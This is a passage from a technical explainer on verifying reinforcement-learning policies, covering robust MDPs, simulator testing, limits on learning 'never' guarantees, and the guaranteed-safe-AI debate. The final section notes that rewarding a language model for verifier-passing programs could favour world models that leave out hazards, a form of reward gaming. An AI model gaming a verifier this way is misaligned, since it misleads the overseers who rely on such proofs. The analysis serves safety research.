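V(s) = max over a of min over μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′).

Here V(s) is the guaranteed probability of success from s, and μ is any set of next-state probabilities that lie within the intervals for action a and sum to 1. If a trained network has already fixed the action, the maximum over actions is unnecessary.

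Suppose the first move on the long route ends over the playground with probability 0.05 to 0.15, back at the depot with probability 0.1 to 0.3, and over the river with probability 0.6 to 0.8. In the worst case, the playground has its maximum probability, 0.15, the river has its minimum, 0.6, and the depot has the remaining 0.25. A drone that returns to the depot faces the same risk again, so the risk x of reaching the playground satisfies x = 0.15 + 0.25x, which gives x = 0.2. The drone therefore avoids the playground with probability at least 0.8, and the requirement holds for every model in the range.

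Checking an obligation takes far more data than checking a requirement, because the unknown wind also affects which route is optimal. With the fine of 5 points, the short route is worth 9 − 6a and the long route 8 − 5b, where a and b are their crossing probabilities. Suppose 70 of 100 short flights and 90 of 100 long flights avoid the playground. If the 5% error is split between the two confidence intervals, the short route is worth 6.3 to 8.1 points and the long route 6.8 to 8.0. These ranges overlap, so the data do not show which route the drone ought to take, although a drone that takes the long route meets the requirement. If the proportions stayed the same, separating the two values would take about 2,950 flights on each route, while establishing only that the long route meets the requirement would take 82 flights.

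Interval MDPs can be far too pessimistic because they treat each transition as a separate unknown. The same wind affects both of the drone's routes. Suppose the designers know that the short route crosses the playground three times as often as the long one, whatever the wind. If the short flights put a between 0.27 and 0.33, then b must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, even if the long flights alone would allow a range of 0.04 to 0.16.

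A parametric MDP captures such connections by writing the transition probabilities as formulas in a few shared unknowns. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, illustrate their method with a Mars rover that receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels. At each position, the probability that a command gets through is a known weighted sum of the two unknown reliabilities. The method has three steps:

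1. It computes a confidence interval for each transition from the recorded runs.
2. It treats each interval as a constraint on the unknowns and finds the region that satisfies all the constraints.
3. It computes the range of each transition probability over that region and runs a robust check with these narrower ranges.

One rover benchmark has 191,868 states and six unknowns. With 100,000 recorded runs and a confidence level of 99.9%, separate intervals placed the optimal policy's probability of success between 0 and 0.797, a range that cannot establish any useful requirement. The new method used the same data and placed it between 0.488 and 0.515. It took 115 seconds, compared with 92 for separate intervals.

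In step 3, the worst case can still have different reliabilities in different states, although the real ones are fixed. The result is therefore cautious but sound. Requiring a single consistent set of values makes the problem NP-hard in general.

The region in step 2 can be empty. For the drone, this would happen if the long flights put b between 0.15 and 0.20, since no wind could then produce both sets of data. Schnitzer and colleagues treat an empty region as evidence against the assumed structure. A check with separate intervals would still return an answer from the same data. But the region can also be non-empty when the structure is wrong, and the narrow range may then exclude the true value.

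### Testing a trained network in a simulator

A walking robot has too many possible states to list, so engineers often test its network in a simulator and draw statistical conclusions from the runs. This is statistical model checking. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, draw random scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances, and run the network in each up to a time limit. If none of N scenarios violates the requirement, the probability of a violation is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ, provided that

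(1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ δ.

For ε = δ = 1%, N must be at least 459. This minimum does not depend on the size of the state space or the network, which is the method's main advantage.

Curcio and colleagues applied this test to 25 policies from a public collection, trained with seven standard algorithms on four simulated robots. Six passed the safety check. Four of these controlled a one-legged hopper, and none of the four policies for the humanoid passed. The other 19 do not necessarily fail in more than 1% of scenarios, because a policy with a 0.5% failure rate would still fail a test of 459 scenarios about nine times in ten.

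They also train their own policies in a loop. When a candidate fails, the program adds the failed scenarios to the training set and produces a new candidate. Their humanoid policy passed, with a verified lower bound of 12,240 on its total reward. The certificate establishes with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a fall or a reward below that bound within the time limit. Their claim that the robot "never falls regardless of its initial state" is stronger than this.

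Even that confidence is probably too high. The printed algorithm tests every candidate at the same δ, so a loop that rejects 20 candidates before accepting one has had 21 chances to accept a bad one by luck. This resembles the mistake that Kueffner and colleagues describe, and dividing δ among the candidates would correct it.

Simulation tests one policy at a time, so it can check whether a network satisfies a requirement but not whether the agent has an obligation, which depends on policies that nobody has run. It also doesn't show whether the simulator is accurate. Curcio and colleagues add artificial noise to the sensors and motors to allow for inaccuracies, which helps if the real errors resemble the noise.

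### Why "never" is harder than "not within an hour"

Most of the guarantees so far have a time limit or concern flights that soon end. Suppose instead that a drone patrols the city indefinitely, with the same probability h of crashing at every step. It survives n steps with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 0.001, it survives 1,000 steps with probability 0.37 and eventually crashes with probability 1. The probability that the drone never crashes is 1 when h is 0 and drops to 0 for any h above 0, however small.

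No finite sample without a crash can show whether the per-step crash probability h is zero or just very small. After 10,000 steps without a crash, the 95% upper confidence bound on h is about 0.0003. That bound guarantees a survival probability of at least 0.74 over the next 1,000 steps. It guarantees nothing for an unlimited patrol, because a robust checker will pick a positive h from the interval, and any positive h makes an eventual crash certain. More data narrow the interval for h, but the interval for the probability of never crashing remains 0 to 1.

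This is also an obstacle to learning. An algorithm is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with high probability, it finds a policy close to the best one after a number of steps fixed in advance. That number may depend on the size of the MDP and the required accuracy, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Efficient PAC algorithms exist for discounted rewards. Alur and colleagues prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of goals "never enter a bad state".

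The proof uses two environments that look alike. Suppose a drone can stay over the depot forever or move to the river and remain there. One place is safe, and the other carries a tiny risk of a crash at every step. A policy that survives forever with probability at least 0.9 when the depot is safe survives with probability at most 0.1 when the river is safe instead. If the algorithm stops after 10,000 steps and the risk is 0.00001 per step, about 90% of samples contain no crash. From those samples the algorithm cannot tell which place is safe, so it would need a policy that is good in both environments, and no such policy exists.

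Yang, Littman and Carbin determine exactly which goals in linear temporal logic (LTL) are learnable in this sense. Their theorem in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* is that an LTL goal is PAC-learnable if and only if some fixed number of steps always suffices to decide whether a run satisfies it. "Avoid the playground for 100 steps" qualifies, but "always avoid the playground" and "eventually reach the hospital" do not. For the goals that don't qualify, they construct environments in which any algorithm needs at least

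N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

samples, where δ is the permitted probability of failure and p is the probability of the rare transition that reveals which environment the agent is in. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 samples if p is 0.001 and 161,000 if p is 0.00001. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no number fixed in advance is enough. In experiments with existing algorithms, the number of samples needed also rose steeply as p fell.

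A deadline avoids the problem for the delivery drone. If its battery lasts at most 60 moves, "never over the playground during the flight" means the same as "not within 60 moves". For a system that runs for years, a deadline restricts the question to a stated period, which is often what a regulator or an insurer wants to know about.

Other positive results add an assumption about the environment:

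- **The possible transitions.** Kueffner and colleagues assume that engineers know which transitions can happen and need to learn only their probabilities. If a crash is known to be impossible in some state, no data are needed to rule it out there.
- **A smallest probability.** If every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 2,995 steps without a crash rule out the hazard with 95% confidence, and "never" follows.
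- **Certain arrival.** *Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) assumes that from every state the agents can reach the target with probability 1. This gives the problem an effective time limit, and the results for finite runs carry over.

The data cannot confirm these assumptions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) propose estimating quantities such as the smallest probability and refining the estimates as the agent learns, and they prove that the policy becomes optimal in the limit. Eventual success therefore does not depend on the assumption, but an engineer cannot tell from the theorem how good the policy is at any given moment.

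Delgrange recommends discounted temporal logics, some of which are PAC-learnable. Discounting removes the jump at zero, but late failures count for little, as they did with discounted costs. With γ = 0.99 and a 0.001 chance of crashing at each step, a crash is certain eventually but counts as a risk of only about 0.09. That figure is too low for a designer who wants to prevent the crash, though it may be acceptable to one who cares about when it happens.

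### What has to be true outside the model

Even with a narrow interval and a sensible deadline, a guarantee about the model holds for next week's flights only if the labels are correct, the drone observes its state, other agents behave as modelled, the dynamics stay the same, and nobody changes the policy.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, point out that a temporal formula depends only on the labels of the states a run visits. If the city extends the playground and nobody updates the map, the drone may therefore fly over children on every trip while Storm still computes 0.9. More flight data won't reveal the mistake if the engineers label the data using the same map. They need an independent source, such as recent aerial photographs. They can also label cautiously, marking every cell that might belong to the playground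 but only those that certainly belong to the hospital.

A policy in an MDP also receives the true state, whereas a real drone relies on a position sensor. If the sensor is wrong, the network may choose an action that suits the reported position but not the actual one. The step-wise checks described earlier can prove that the network's decision stays the same under any sensor error up to a given size. For larger errors, the engineers can add the sensor reading to the state. If a misreading makes the drone take the short route on 4% of its flights, it avoids the playground with probability 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.7 = 0.892. This works because the policy is fixed. Obligations are harder to check, because an optimal policy for an agent with faulty sensors may have to remember earlier readings.

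Other agents, unlike the wind, can respond to the drone. Suppose the drone diverts over the playground whenever it meets another aircraft at the river. If other aircraft are there 10% of the time, it avoids the playground with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Once their pilots learn that the drone always gives way, they may start using the river route more often. If they are there half the time, the probability falls to 0.45, even though the drone's policy and the weather are unchanged. Game models treat the pilots' behaviour as choices. The modeller can then assume either that the pilots behave in the worst possible way for the drone or that they pursue their own goals. The first assumption may be so pessimistic that no useful policy passes, and the second fails if the modeller has misjudged the pilots' goals.

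The dynamics may also drift. If the engineers recorded all their flights in summer, winter winds might lower the long route's probability of avoiding the playground from 0.9 to 0.7. Runtime monitoring can detect this, but it is slow if it counts only crossings. With Hoeffding's inequality, it takes about 600 flights to establish with 95% confidence that a true probability of 0.7 is below 0.75, and by then the drone will have crossed the playground about 180 times. Monitoring the conditions that the check assumes is much faster. A wind gauge can show on the first stormy day that conditions are outside the range the check covered, and the operator can ground the drone until someone repeats the check with new data.

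Some monitors intervene as well as observe, like the shields described earlier. Marzari and colleagues discuss control-theoretic certificates that modify or reject unsafe actions while the system runs. When a neural network learns the certificate from data, someone still has to verify that network.

Finally, the result of a check applies only to the policy that was checked. Further training, or compressing the network to fit a smaller chip, can change the policy's actions in a few important states, as the edits in Gross's experiment did. Operators can lock the weights and repeat the check after every update. This is practical when a check takes a minute and updates arrive monthly, but not for an agent that learns from every flight. Delgrange considers training first and verifying afterwards too brittle for such agents. One alternative is safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy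 only if it does at least as well as the old one in every model consistent with the data. Existing methods need a lot of data and do not scale to general state spaces.

The confidence level on a certificate does not account for these risks. Suppose an engineer thinks that each of the five premises has a 2% chance of being false. With the 5% from the data, the chance that something is wrong could be as high as 15%, and only the 5% comes from a theorem rather than the engineer's judgement.

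### The dispute over guaranteed safety

Some AI safety researchers want to extend this kind of proof to much more general agents. Their proposal, often called guaranteed safe AI, combines a model of the world, a formal specification of acceptable behaviour and a verifier that proves the agent meets the specification in the model. Researchers disagree about whether any world model can be good enough to support a strong guarantee.

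Delgrange argues that agents should learn world models that a model checker can analyse. The verifier would certify both the specification and the quality of the model, and update both certifications as the agent learns. If traffic in a warehouse changes and the safety margin shrinks, the verifier could reject risky changes to the policy and direct the agent to collect data where the model is weak. When the agent meets something new, a language model would write a PRISM program that describes it, then correct the program using any counterexamples the verifier returns. This approach addresses the objection that a single check soon goes out of date, and it makes the premises explicit so that other people can test them.

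The main objection is that the proof is only as reliable as the world model, and the usual evidence for the model, including any estimate of its error, comes from situations the agent has already met. That evidence can miss hazards such as the forklifts on Delgrange's warehouse shortcut. The unlearnability results strengthen the objection because they show that data alone cannot support a guarantee about rare hazards over unlimited time. Recalibration can begin only after some sign of the hazard appears, and the first sign of a severe hazard may be the accident itself.

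Delgrange's suggestion to reward the language model when its programs pass verification could make this worse. A program that leaves out the forklifts passes more easily than one that includes them, so the reward may favour models with missing hazards. Delgrange also proposes testing the programs against new observations, but this would correct the problem only in places the agent visits and observes.

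Supporters can reply that a world model need not be accurate if it covers enough possibilities. A model that allows any wind up to a physical limit supports a valid proof even if nobody knows how often each wind occurs. But every possibility the modeller adds makes the requirement harder to meet. In the rover benchmark, separate intervals covered a broad range of possibilities but gave a lower bound of 0. Schnitzer and colleagues got a useful bound by adding knowledge of how the satellite channels work. The dispute is therefore about whether someone can write a model for a given task that includes what will happen but still allows a useful policy to pass.

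For a drone on a few mapped routes this seems achievable, because engineers can list most of the hazards and ground the drone when the wind exceeds the limit. They have no comparable list for an agent that deals with people and other software across the internet. Delgrange's agenda does not include a tested model for such an environment, and the certificates that Curcio and colleagues produced apply to simulated robots. To get the stronger guarantee, the drone's operator has to cancel deliveries on windy days. A general-purpose agent would have to refuse every task that its model does not cover, which could be most of the work its owners want it to do.
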